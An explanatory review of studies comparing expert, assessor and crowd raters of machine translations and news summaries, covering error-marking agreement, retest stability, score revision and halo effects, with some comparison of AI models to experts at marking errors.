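Translation systems have improved since 2020, and their remaining errors are harder to spot. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of raters on English–Russian translations by newer systems, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Most of the researchers worked at the Russian technology company Yandex. They took 300 passages from the 2024 and 2025 WMT competitions, with two translations of each, and favoured difficult passages whose translations differed. Of the 600 translations, 52 were human.

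The experts came from a pool of 35 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. The assessors came from a pool of 82 in-house raters who had passed a test of advanced English but needed no training or experience in translation. Both groups were native Russian speakers and received the same training materials. The third group, the WMT annotators, had already rated the translations for the competition. Experts typically spent 14 minutes on a passage and assessors spent five minutes, and WMT annotators spent about 68 seconds in the 2025 campaign.

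### Marking and matching errors

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) introduced RATE, the method that the experts and assessors used. The rater highlights each error, names its type and gives it a severity from 1 to 5. Severity 1 is for errors that other translators might not count as mistakes, while severities 4 and 5 are for serious errors, such as those that distort the meaning. The rater then scores the translation's accuracy and fluency, each from 0 to 100.

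RATE marks convert easily to MQM points. Errors of severity 4 or 5 count as major, errors of severity 2 or 3 count as minor, and errors of severity 1 do not count.

The WMT annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a rater marks errors as major or minor and then gives the translation a single score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) designed ESA because MQM is slow and requires experts, who are scarce for some languages.

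Three experts independently marked each translation. The researchers used two of them as references and compared the third expert, the assessors and the WMT annotators with each reference in turn. Two marks match if they overlap by at least one character, and each mark can match only one other. Recall is the share of the reference expert's marks that the rater also made, and precision is the share of the rater's marks that match the reference. F1 combines the two:

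F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference expert marks five errors and a rater marks four, two of which overlap with the expert's. Recall is 2/5, or 40%, precision is 2/4, or 50%, and F1 is 44%. Unlike kappa, F1 does not correct for chance agreement. The marked errors totaled about 16% of the source text's length in characters, so even marks placed at random would sometimes match.

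The table gives the averages against the two reference experts. "Serious errors found" is recall for errors that the reference expert rated 4 or 5. The last column is an estimate of how many errors each group marked, calculated from that group's recall and precision and the reference experts' average of 5.35 marks per translation.

| Rater | Recall | Precision | F1 | Serious errors found | Same choice of better translation | Marks per translation (estimate) |
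|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% | 65.3% | 75.3% | 5.7 |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 4.5 |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7% | 49.8% | 65.0% | 3.7 |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 42.7% | 1.1 |

Experts matched the reference experts best, but even they found fewer than half of the errors that a colleague had marked. They found 65.3% of the serious errors. This figure falls to 54.0% if a match also requires the third expert to have rated the error's severity at least 3.

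### Few marks, often confirmed

The WMT annotators had the highest precision of any group, including the experts. They marked only about one error per translation, and an expert will usually agree with raters who mark only the most obvious errors, so their higher precision does not mean that they judged errors more accurately. Experts also marked debatable errors, on which other experts often disagreed. When a WMT annotator called an error major, an expert confirmed it as serious 62.8% of the time, close to the 65.3% for the third expert. The WMT annotators were weak on recall, missing nearly three quarters of the serious errors.

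A mark that no reference expert shares may still point to a real error. In an exercise on 600 other translations, experts marked errors, read an error report from an AI model and then revised their marks. The average rose from 5.60 to 7.04 marks per translation. The experts may have deferred to the report, but they may also have noticed errors they had missed. If so, precision measured against one expert's first attempt understates how many marks are correct.

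WMT annotators agreed with the experts on which translation was better in only 42.7% of pairs. This is below the 50% expected from random picks, probably because of ties. The comparison uses MQM points, so a rater who marks no errors in either translation gives both the same perfect score. With about one marked error per translation, such ties were probably common. WMT ranks systems by the annotators' 0–100 scores instead, which might have separated some of the tied translations.

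### One translation or two on the screen

Assessors' F1 rose by 5.1 points when they saw two translations side by side, leaving them only 2.7 points behind the third expert. Nearly all the gain came from recall, which rose by 7.5 points while precision rose by 0.7, probably because a difference between two translations draws attention to a possible error in one of them.

The side-by-side display brought assessors close to experts at finding errors in general, but it made less difference on the other measures. Assessors found 5.9 percentage points more of the serious errors with it, but were still 9.6 points behind the expert. Their choice of the better translation matched the experts' 3.0 points more often, which left a gap of 7.3 points. With 300 pairs, each of these percentages has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, so the 3-point gain could easily be chance.

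The experts always saw two translations, so the fair comparison is with assessors who also saw two. Comparing them with assessors who saw only one would confound the effect of expertise with the effect of the display.

Professional translators also benefit from seeing two translations side by side. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professionals mark MQM errors in translations shown one at a time and side by side. The researchers then measured how well three raters agreed on which of two translations was better, or whether the two were tied. The side-by-side display raised alpha from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese–English and from 0.235 to 0.359 for English–German. These figures measure agreement between raters, whereas Popov and colleagues measured conformity to reference experts.

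Song and colleagues also checked whether a rater who marked an error in one translation marked the same error in another. When the professionals saw one translation at a time, they consistently marked only 26.8% of shared errors in Chinese–English and 45.1% in English–German. When they saw translations side by side, the figures were 67.5% and 78.7%. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from individual raters differing from their own earlier judgments, despite their professional training.

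The side-by-side display was also slightly cheaper. Popov and colleagues estimate that having assessors rate 10,000 translations would cost $6,500 if the translations were shown in pairs and $6,865 if shown singly. Experts would cost $48,920.

### Expertise, instructions and time

The WMT annotators differed from the other raters in both method and background, so *Beyond Prompts* cannot show which mattered more. The earlier RATE study partly separates the two, because its assessors used the same method as the WMT annotators, ESA. It covered 497 passages from the 2024 competition, each with one human and seven machine translations. Thirteen professional translators rated the translations with RATE.

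| Rater | Method | Median minutes per translation | Errors marked per translation | Share of experts' errors also marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | ESA | 0.57 | 0.65 | 21% |
| Assessors | ESA | 2.46 | 3.34 | 52% |
| Experts | RATE | 6.31 | 4.66 | – |

Using almost the same method, assessors marked five times as many errors as WMT annotators, so ESA itself cannot explain why the WMT annotators marked so few. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the protocol.

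Time may also explain the difference. The assessors spent more than four times as long on each translation as the WMT annotators. Dividing the average number of errors by the median time gives about 1.1 errors per minute for WMT annotators, 1.4 for assessors and 0.7 for experts. This calculation is rough, and the first errors in a passage are usually the easiest to find, but it suggests that the WMT annotators may have stopped sooner. The assessors also had guidelines with extra Russian examples and saw all eight translations together.

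The WMT annotators may not have had less training than the assessors. Popov and colleagues complain that evaluation campaigns often call their raters "experts" without describing their qualifications. The WMT annotators' poor recall is therefore better evidence about quick annotation than about untrained raters.

A difference in instructions can also look like an effect of expertise. In the earlier study, experts gave the human translation the highest overall score, though only by 0.07 points out of 100, while assessors and WMT annotators both ranked it third. This resembles the 2020 result, in which professionals recognised human quality better than crowd workers did. But the experts' overall score averaged accuracy and fluency, whereas the ESA scale describes how much of the meaning a translation preserves. On accuracy alone, the experts also ranked the human translation third, behind the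 same two machine translations that the assessors preferred. They ranked it first for fluency, at 87.1 against 84.1 for the next best.

Raters who find very different numbers of errors can still rank systems similarly. The overall scores from the WMT annotators and from the assessors each put 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts' scores. But the WMT annotators' scores separated the eight systems into only two statistically distinct groups, compared with six for the assessors and seven for the experts.

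### Agreement among the assessors

The comparison with reference experts measures only conformity, but the earlier study gives some evidence of agreement among assessors. Three assessors rated every passage with ESA, and on average one assessor marked 59% of the errors that another marked. The overlap between assessors and experts was 52% or 65%, depending on whose errors are taken as the total, averaging 58.5%. Assessors therefore agreed with each other about as much as with experts, which gives no sign that they share a standard different from the experts'.

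That study has no matching figure for experts because only one expert rated each passage. The 59% cannot be compared with the experts' F1 of 45.5% from the later study, because the passages were different and the overlap measure counts a translation as complete agreement when one rater marked nothing in it. So neither study shows whether experts agree with one another more than assessors do.

Popov and colleagues also calculated F1 between pairs of annotators in other language pairs. Annotators using MQM reached 35.7% for English–German and 42.9% for Chinese–English. With ESA, the figures were 27.2% for Czech–German, 22.6% for English–Italian and 16.7% for English–Chinese. The WMT annotators' F1 of 20.6% against the Russian experts is within this ESA range. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports low agreement on where errors are, with human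 annotators reaching an F1 of at most 51%.

Trained in-house assessors are not typical of crowd workers recruited online. For *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) hired 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to score written German–English translations. Only 42 passed a test that required them to mark down deliberately damaged translations and to score repeated ones similarly. Even when only these workers' scores were counted, the human translation came last. But the workers compared each translation with an English reference and never saw the source, as in WMT's own Chinese–English ratings in 2020.

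### Students and professionals on literary translations

The gap between more and less experienced raters can be much larger when the judgment depends on style. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, had language students and professional translators score translations of literary paragraphs from 0 to 6. Professionals scored the published human translation above those of the best machines for 94.4% of paragraphs, averaged over three language pairs. Students did so for 48.3%, averaged over the same pairs, though they rated more paragraphs.

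Here too, the gap narrowed when the task changed. When the same students had to choose the best and worst of four or five translations, they preferred the human translation 77.8% of the time on average across those three language pairs. Part of the gain probably comes from removing ties, which count against the human translation when raters give scores. But the students could evidently see differences that they had not recorded in their scores.

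These percentages assume that the published translation is the best one. Zhang and colleagues justify this by the translators' training and access to the whole book. On the paragraphs that both groups scored, students agreed with professionals about as well as with one another (average rank correlations of 0.359 and 0.346, respectively). There is no figure for agreement between professionals, so the study provides evidence that professionals were better at recognising published translations, but not that they were more consistent.

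### Models measured against experts

AI models can now match an expert's error marks better than another expert does, which shows how little experts agree with each other. Popov and colleagues obtained an F1 of 48.7% using GPT-5.4 with short instructions and two examples, and 52.1% by combining the reports of three models. The third expert had reached 45.5%. The combined models agreed with the experts on which translation was better in 69.3% of pairs, slightly more than the side-by-side assessors but less than the third expert's 75.3%.

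These scores are still far from the highest possible. If the two reference experts agree about as well as other experts do, a rater who copied one of them exactly would score 100% against that expert and about 45% against the other, averaging roughly 73%. The researchers also developed their instructions by comparing alternatives on these same 600 translations, which probably inflates the models' scores somewhat.

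The models' lead over the third expert also depends on how marks are matched. Popov and colleagues tried a stricter rule from *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026), which gives partial credit according to how much two marks overlap. If a rater marks ten characters and the expert marks five of them, the match earns half credit for precision and full credit for recall. Under this rule, the third expert's F1 falls to about 40%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both beat the third expert under the looser rule, fall to 36.8% and 39.6% because they tend to mark longer stretches of text.

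## The same rater judging the same text twice

When two translators mark different errors in the same text, they may have different standards, or each may be inconsistent. The only way to tell which is to show each translator the same text again without saying it is a repeat.

Researchers rarely ask the same rater to judge the same text twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, more than half of them about machine translation. Even fewer studies retest both experts and crowd workers on the same material. One is the 2013 WMT competition.

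### What affects the result

The delay between ratings matters because a rater who sees an item again after ten minutes may remember the first answer. Of the 56 papers, 15 gave too little information to work out the delay, and most of the others repeated items in the same session. Two papers compared delays, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, self-agreement fell as the delay grew.

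After a long delay, a drop in self-agreement is hard to interpret. Self-agreement falls as raters forget their first judgments, but it also falls if their standards change, for example through weeks of practice. One study of 25 annotators set out to measure this effect of practice.

When raters compare two answers, the position of each answer on the screen matters too. Suppose a rater has a firm preference in 60% of pairs and picks the left-hand answer in the rest. The rater will repeat every choice if the answers appear in the same positions again, but only 60% of them if the researcher swaps left and right. Swapping is therefore a stricter test of stability, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* uses it. The order of the items can have a similar effect, because a mediocre translation may look better after a terrible one. Repeating the items in the same order repeats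 this effect, which makes the rater's judgments look more stable.

A coarse scale also makes raters look more consistent. Suppose a rater's second score on a 0–100 scale differs from the first by a random whole number between −5 and 5. The two scores match exactly about 9% of the time, but if they are sorted into five equal bins, they fall in the same bin about 89% of the time. Correcting for chance barely narrows this gap. If the scores are spread evenly, kappa is about 0.08 on the full scale and 0.86 with the bins.

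Fine scales can still be useful because they let researchers detect careless workers without expert labels. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) tested two such checks on Mechanical Turk in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The checks raised workers' self-agreement by up to 0.101 in kappa and agreement between workers by up to 0.144.

### Researchers and Mechanical Turk workers

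Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013), in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, report both kinds of agreement for two groups of raters. One group was researchers who had entered the competition. They were experts in machine translation, but usually computer scientists or computational linguists, not translators. The other was 463 Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $0.25 for every three ranking tasks. The organisers rejected work from any worker who failed more than half of at least ten control comparisons, on which the researchers had strongly agreed.

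In each task, the rater saw a source sentence, a reference translation and five machine translations, and ranked the five from best to worst. Each ranking produced ten pairwise comparisons with three possible outcomes (better, worse or tied). The table gives the kappas, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Language pair | Researchers with themselves | Workers with themselves | Researchers with each other | Workers with each other |
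|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.483 | 0.478 | 0.342 | 0.279 |
| German–English | 0.643 | 0.515 | 0.443 | 0.324 |
| Spanish–English | 0.605 | 0.537 | 0.415 | 0.295 |
| French–English | 0.585 | 0.565 | 0.405 | 0.321 |
| Russian–English | 0.363 | 0.477 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| English–Czech | 0.547 | 0.242 | 0.408 | 0.075 |
| English–German | 0.649 | 0.452 | 0.457 | 0.239 |
| English–Spanish | 0.468 | 0.492 | 0.333 | 0.249 |
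| English–French | 0.630 | 0.486 | 0.434 | 0.237 |
| English–Russian | 0.582 | 0.500 | 0.416 | 0.207 |
| Average into English | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.384 | 0.309 |
| Average out of English | 0.575 | 0.434 | 0.410 | 0.201 |
| Average of all ten | 0.556 | 0.474 | 0.397 | 0.255 |

On average, kappa was 0.142 higher between researchers than between workers. Some of this gap exists because individual workers were less consistent when they repeated a judgment, and some because their settled preferences differed more. Treating kappa as a share of the variation in judgments roughly separates the two. Agreement between raters is then the share that comes from the translations, and self-agreement is the share that comes from the translations and each rater's settled preferences combined. The remaining variation is random.

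| Source of variation | Researchers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| The translations | 39.7% | 25.5% |
| Raters' settled preferences | 15.9% | 21.9% |
| Random variation within raters | 44.4% | 52.6% |

Random variation is about 8 points higher among the workers, and variation from settled preferences is about 6 points higher. By this calculation, variation within raters accounts for 57% of the gap and differences between raters account for 43%.

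Another method attributes only 41% of the gap to instability. It divides agreement between raters by self-agreement to estimate how well their settled preferences match, which gives 0.71 for researchers and 0.54 for workers. If the workers' preferences had matched as well as the researchers' did, their agreement would have been 0.71 times their self-agreement of 0.474, or about 0.34. Instability would then explain the remaining difference from the researchers' agreement. The data are not precise enough to say more than that instability explains roughly half of the gap.

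Workers were nearly as stable as the researchers when they judged translations into English. By the first method, instability explains only 28% of the gap for these translations, compared with 68% for translations into other languages. This is likely because many workers had a weak grasp of the other language. They could judge an English translation by comparing it with the English reference, even if they didn't understand the source. In English–Spanish and Russian–English, workers were more stable than the researchers.

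Bojar and colleagues could not tell whether the workers had lower agreement because they rushed, because the researchers knew the competing systems well, or for some other reason. The following year, WMT went back to using only experts because agreement had been so low for some language pairs.

Some of these figures come from very few people. Vela and van Genabith (2015), in *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, found that only 12 of the 38 English–German researchers had judged any sentence more than once. Those 12 repeated between 3 and 240 sentences each. In 2012, self-agreement for Spanish–English was a perfect 1.000 because there was so little data.

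### Translation students on the same task

Vela and van Genabith also repeated the English–German ranking with translation students. In a first round, each person received 180 sentences, 20 of them twice. The 17 people who reached repeated sentences had an average self-agreement of 0.745, and 22 students in a second round averaged 0.772. Both figures are higher than the researchers' 0.649, which suggests that training in translation makes raters more stable.

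However, the students' kappas are probably too high. For ten of the 17 people in the first round, the published chance agreement is below one third, the minimum possible with three outcomes. Raising those ten values to one third lowers the average kappa from 0.745 to about 0.70. The second round probably has the same problem. The students also saw the repeated sentences within a single set of 200, so some may have remembered their first rankings.

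Self-agreement differed much more between individuals than between the groups. In the first round, the published values ranged from 0.469 to 1.000, even though the raters had similar training and did the same task.

### Error marks repeated after two months

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, retested raters after two months, when they were unlikely to remember individual answers. The raters judged the same English–German translations from WMT 2023, with the documents in the same order. The ESA group were bilingual speakers or translators, and the MQM group were professionals experienced in that method.

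The researchers measured agreement between raters by comparing two groups that had used ESA, and their own MQM group with WMT's MQM annotators. The last two rows of the table show how often raters marked an error in a segment where they or another rater had marked one in the first judgment.

| Measure | ESA, same rater | MQM, same rater | ESA, different raters | MQM, different raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
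| Correlation of scores (Pearson) | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Segments with any error | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Segments with a major error | 82.6% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 62.9% |

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA raters were more consistent with themselves than the other group, but the ESA raters' rank correlations were lower. The two groups were almost equally stable on segments with major errors.

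The MQM professionals were much less stable in the exact errors they marked. They marked an overlapping stretch of text again in only 29.3% of cases, and gave it the same severity and category in only 11.6%. They may not have been typical, though. They averaged 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's MQM annotators had marked 3.37, and they missed about a quarter of the nonsense passages the researchers had planted. The retest shows that professional experience does not guarantee stability, but it is weak evidence about how stable careful professionals are.

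With ESA, raters agreed with other people (0.482) more than with themselves (0.403). This is mathematically possible if the second ESA group was much more stable than the first. The correlation between two groups cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so the second group's self-correlation would have to be at least 0.482² / 0.403, or about 0.58. Alternatively, the raters may have taken less care when they had to do the whole job again.

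### Stable raters or the same suggestions

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a program based on GPT-4 marked possible errors, and 21 professional translators corrected the marks and then scored the translation from 0 to 100. About 30% of the translators, or roughly six people, redid their work two months later. The table compares their rank correlations with those from ordinary ESA.

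| Type of score | Ordinary ESA, same rater | Pre-marked errors, same rater | Ordinary ESA, different raters | Pre-marked errors, different raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given directly by the rater | 0.222 | 0.486 | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Calculated from the error marks | 0.282 | 0.689 | 0.327 | 0.671 |

Much of the agreement on error marks comes from translators leaving the program's marks unchanged both times. The published breakdown of edits implies that they left them unchanged in about 65% of segments. Even if they decided independently each time, they would do so on both occasions, and so produce identical marks, in at least 42% of segments.

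The translators still used their own judgement. The researchers damaged some translations without letting the program mark the damage, and translators marked 71% of these passages themselves, compared with 56% for raters using ordinary ESA. After seeing one of these passages, translators accepted 73% of the program's marks in the next document, down from 84% in the one before.

Zouhar and colleagues rely more on the direct scores, because only the translators assigned them. But the translators saw the marks before choosing a score, so the same marks could lead them to the same score. The marks do seem useful, since the direct scores matched WMT's separate MQM scores somewhat better than ordinary ESA scores did. They may also introduce a bias. Both the program and the assisted translators ranked a GPT-4 system first among the 13 translation sources, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the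 method favours systems built on the same model as the program.

The results show that pre-marked errors make ratings more repeatable, but not that the raters become more stable. A better test would give the translators a different program's suggestions on the second occasion, or none at all. If their scores stayed similar, their own judgment would have become steadier, but if the scores changed with the suggestions, the original repeatability came mostly from anchoring on the first suggestions.

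### Overall ratings and specific complaints

A rater can give the same text similar quality scores twice but identify different errors in it each time. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) studied spoken descriptions that make films accessible to blind viewers. One professional describer for Italian and one for German judged scripts by two AI systems and by human professionals, without knowing the source. They rated each description from one to five stars and chose from 24 kinds of error. Each rater judged 30 groups of three descriptions twice.

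Self-agreement on the star ratings was high, with a kappa of 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. The Italian describer never gave five stars, so the Italian scale effectively had four points. The sources also differed greatly in quality, which makes it easier to rate them consistently. In German, human descriptions averaged 4.1 stars, compared with 2.4 and 2.0 for the AI systems.

The describers were less consistent about specific errors. The average overlap between their first and second sets of error tags was 0.53 for Italian and 0.56 for German, where 1 means identical tags. For example, if a describer chooses two tags the first time and only one of them the second time, the overlap is 0.5. Kappa was between 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical or awkward language, but only 0.29 for bad descriptions of characters and 0.04 for a "contextual gap".

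The lowest kappas may be partly due to rare tags, which tend to lower kappa. With only 90 repeated descriptions in each language, a change of mind about one or two could noticeably shift the kappa for a rare tag. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a describer can check grammar against known rules but can only notice missing context by guessing what a viewer needs to know.

### Noise or a difference of view

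Abercrombie and colleagues propose using retests to interpret disagreement. If raters disagree with each other but each gives the same answer again, they probably hold different views, which may be equally valid, so taking a majority vote could erase a legitimate minority opinion. If they also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless, and much of the disagreement is noise.

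In one study, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the workers probably matched their own earlier labels less often than they would have on ordinary text.

| Task | Two workers gave different answers | One worker changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% |
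| Is its tone positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% |
| All tasks | 33.3% | 25.8% |

Across all tasks, workers changed their own answers 77% as often as two workers disagreed with each other, so most of the apparent difference of opinion could have been instability. The strongest sign of settled differences between workers came when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually regard as a more objective question than whether a text is offensive.

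The experiment did not confirm the theory behind the retests. Two researchers with training in language technology labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and settled their disagreements with a third. The labels were not significantly related to how well workers agreed with themselves or each other. But the first two researchers had hardly agreed on some labels, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the labels may have been too unreliable to test the theory.

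The theory also has exceptions in both directions. A careful rater who finds two translations equally good but has to choose one may well choose differently the next time. A rater who has misunderstood the instructions may repeat the same mistake every time, so the disagreement is stable but doesn't reflect a valid point of view.

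## Expert and crowd scores for the same news summaries

Raters can also reach agreement by seeing each other's scores and discussing them. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020), the best-known comparison of experts and crowd workers on summaries, includes such a step. Both groups scored the same summaries of news articles, and the experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did until they revised their scores.

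The researchers took 100 articles at random from a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail stories and collected summaries from 16 models, which other teams had published between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Coherence:** the sentences build on each other and form an organised whole.
- **Factual consistency:** the article supports everything in the summary.
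- **Fluency:** each sentence is grammatical and easy to read.
- **Relevance:** the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.

The crowd workers came from Mechanical Turk and lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. They needed 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. Unlike workers in some later studies, they did not have to pass a test on summaries. The three experts were experts in summarization research, not in editing or journalism. Two had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written a senior thesis on it. Both groups followed the same instructions and could see the full article.

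| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.492 |
| Experts, first round | 0.413 |
| Experts, after revising their scores | 0.713 |

Only the first two figures compare people who worked independently, and in that comparison the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did. The different group sizes do not explain this, because alpha measures agreement between individual raters, not the reliability of their average scores. Fabbri and colleagues considered both figures too low to be acceptable.

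### How the experts revised their scores

In the second round, the experts did not score everything again. They reopened a score only if it differed from another expert's by more than two points, which on a five-point scale means three or four points. What happened next depended on the third expert:

1. If the other two experts were within one point of each other, only the odd one out had to check the score. With scores of 5, 5 and 2, this was the expert who gave the 2.
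2. If there was no clear odd one out, as with scores of 5, 3 and 1, all three experts looked at the summary again.
3. In both cases, the experts could see what the others had given in the first round and could discuss the summary with them.

The procedure was meant to correct obvious mistakes. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that it could pull scores toward the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

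The rule had two weaknesses. It did not make the experts revisit scores on which they already roughly agreed, so an error that all three had missed would remain undetected. It also made the expert in the minority reconsider, even if that expert had noticed a false claim that the other two had missed.

### Why revision raised alpha

Alpha for scores like these depends on the squared difference between raters, so a four-point difference counts as much as sixteen one-point differences. Removing a few large differences can therefore raise alpha a lot. The table gives an invented example with 100 pairs of scores.

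| Difference between two experts | Pairs | Total squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 6 | 54 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 |
| All | 100 | 169 |

The average squared difference is 1.69. If chance would give 2.88, alpha is 1 − 1.69/2.88, or 0.41. If the experts then completely resolved the eight largest differences and changed nothing else, the average would fall to 0.83, and alpha would rise to 0.71, assuming the chance figure stayed the same. Changing scores in 8% of the pairs can therefore raise alpha as much as it rose in *SummEval*.

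Alpha would probably have risen even if the experts had rescored these summaries without seeing each other's scores. Some three-point differences come from a slip or a hasty reading, and a second score will usually be closer to the others. Rescoring only the worst disagreements therefore lowers the average disagreement even if no one's judgment improves. Showing the experts each other's scores gives them another reason to converge.

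### Whether the revised scores are more accurate

Some of the revisions probably corrected mistakes, especially in the scores for factual consistency. An expert who overlooked a false claim can check it against the article after seeing a colleague's low score. Relevance scores can't be checked this way, because two careful readers can disagree about what matters in a story. The experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence after the second round.

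A rise in alpha cannot show how many of the score changes were corrections. Measuring that requires a standard that the discussion could not influence. The researchers could have added known errors to some summaries and checked whether the revised scores reflected those errors better than the first scores did. They could also have asked new experts to score the same summaries independently and checked whether the first or the revised scores were closer to theirs.

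In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested revision on tasks with known answers. Crowd workers read film reviews and estimated the 1-to-10 rating each reviewer had given. They then saw an earlier estimate, either their own or another worker's, and could keep or change it. Alpha rose from 0.819 to 0.892, and the average worker's squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. On a multiple-choice task about mathematical reasoning, alpha rose from 0.685 to 0.731 and accuracy from 83% to 88%.

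Revision can therefore improve agreement and accuracy together, even among non-experts. But these workers reconsidered every item, not just those with large disagreements, and did not discuss the items with each other. The second alpha combines workers who revised their own answers with workers who revised someone else's, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from seeing another person's answer.

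Raters who revise their scores can also end up agreeing more with each other than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Their views had clearly changed, but without an outside standard we cannot tell whether they had improved.

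Researchers nevertheless often treat a rise in agreement as evidence of quality. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha for ratings of product-review summaries rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds, and the paper concludes that this "validates our evaluation framework's robustness". *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts annotate again after revising their instructions, and judges the revision by their agreement. New annotators who had not settled the difficult cases together would be a better test.

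*MAPLE* (2026), a dataset of summaries of medical trials, measured agreement between annotators and then had two reviewers rate the annotations of 50 articles for completeness and conciseness. Neither reviewer knew who the annotators were or what the other reviewer had said, so the ratings, though still opinions, did not come from discussion.

### Crowd agreement on something else

Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for every summary and found that the correlation between the crowd workers' averages and the experts' was close to zero. The crowd workers' alpha of 0.492 therefore doesn't show that they were about as good at the task as the experts had been in the first round.

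Random error cannot explain such a low correlation. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.83 for the average of five crowd workers. For the average of three experts, it gives 0.68 with the first-round alpha and 0.88 with the revised one. If both groups had judged the same qualities, their averages should have correlated at about 0.75 or 0.85, respectively. The workers evidently agreed with one another about something other than what the experts were scoring.

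The groups may have been somewhat closer than a correlation of zero suggests. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, recalculated alpha separately for each dimension and found that agreement between experts and crowd workers was highest for relevance, at 0.247. That would imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 between the two groups' average relevance scores, compared with about 0.74 if they had shared the same idea of relevance.

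The crowd's agreement may come partly from the articles. If workers score every summary of an exciting story higher, they will agree with each other without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. This would raise their alpha but would not help to rank the models. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

### Four scores from one impression

The crowd workers also barely distinguished between the four dimensions. The table gives the average scores for three summaries of an article about a soldier of the Queen's Guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist filmed him.

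| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Confuses the guard with the tourist | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Repeats words and phrases | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

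The second summary is readable but makes it sound as though the tourist fell, and it claims the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it a high score for fluency and a low one for factual consistency. The third is accurate but clumsy, with the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", and the experts scored it high for factual consistency and low for fluency. Within each of the three summaries, the crowd's scores on the four dimensions differ by at most 0.8 points, while the experts' differ by up to 3.3.

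Fabbri and colleagues say that the workers mistook the repetition in the third summary for a factual problem. But the workers scored that summary 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than the first on all four dimensions, so they seem to have reacted to a general sense that something was wrong.

Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression determines every score. It would explain why crowd agreement was almost the same on all four dimensions, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.51 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's recalculation. The experts' alphas ranged from 0.398 for relevance to 0.798 for factual consistency.

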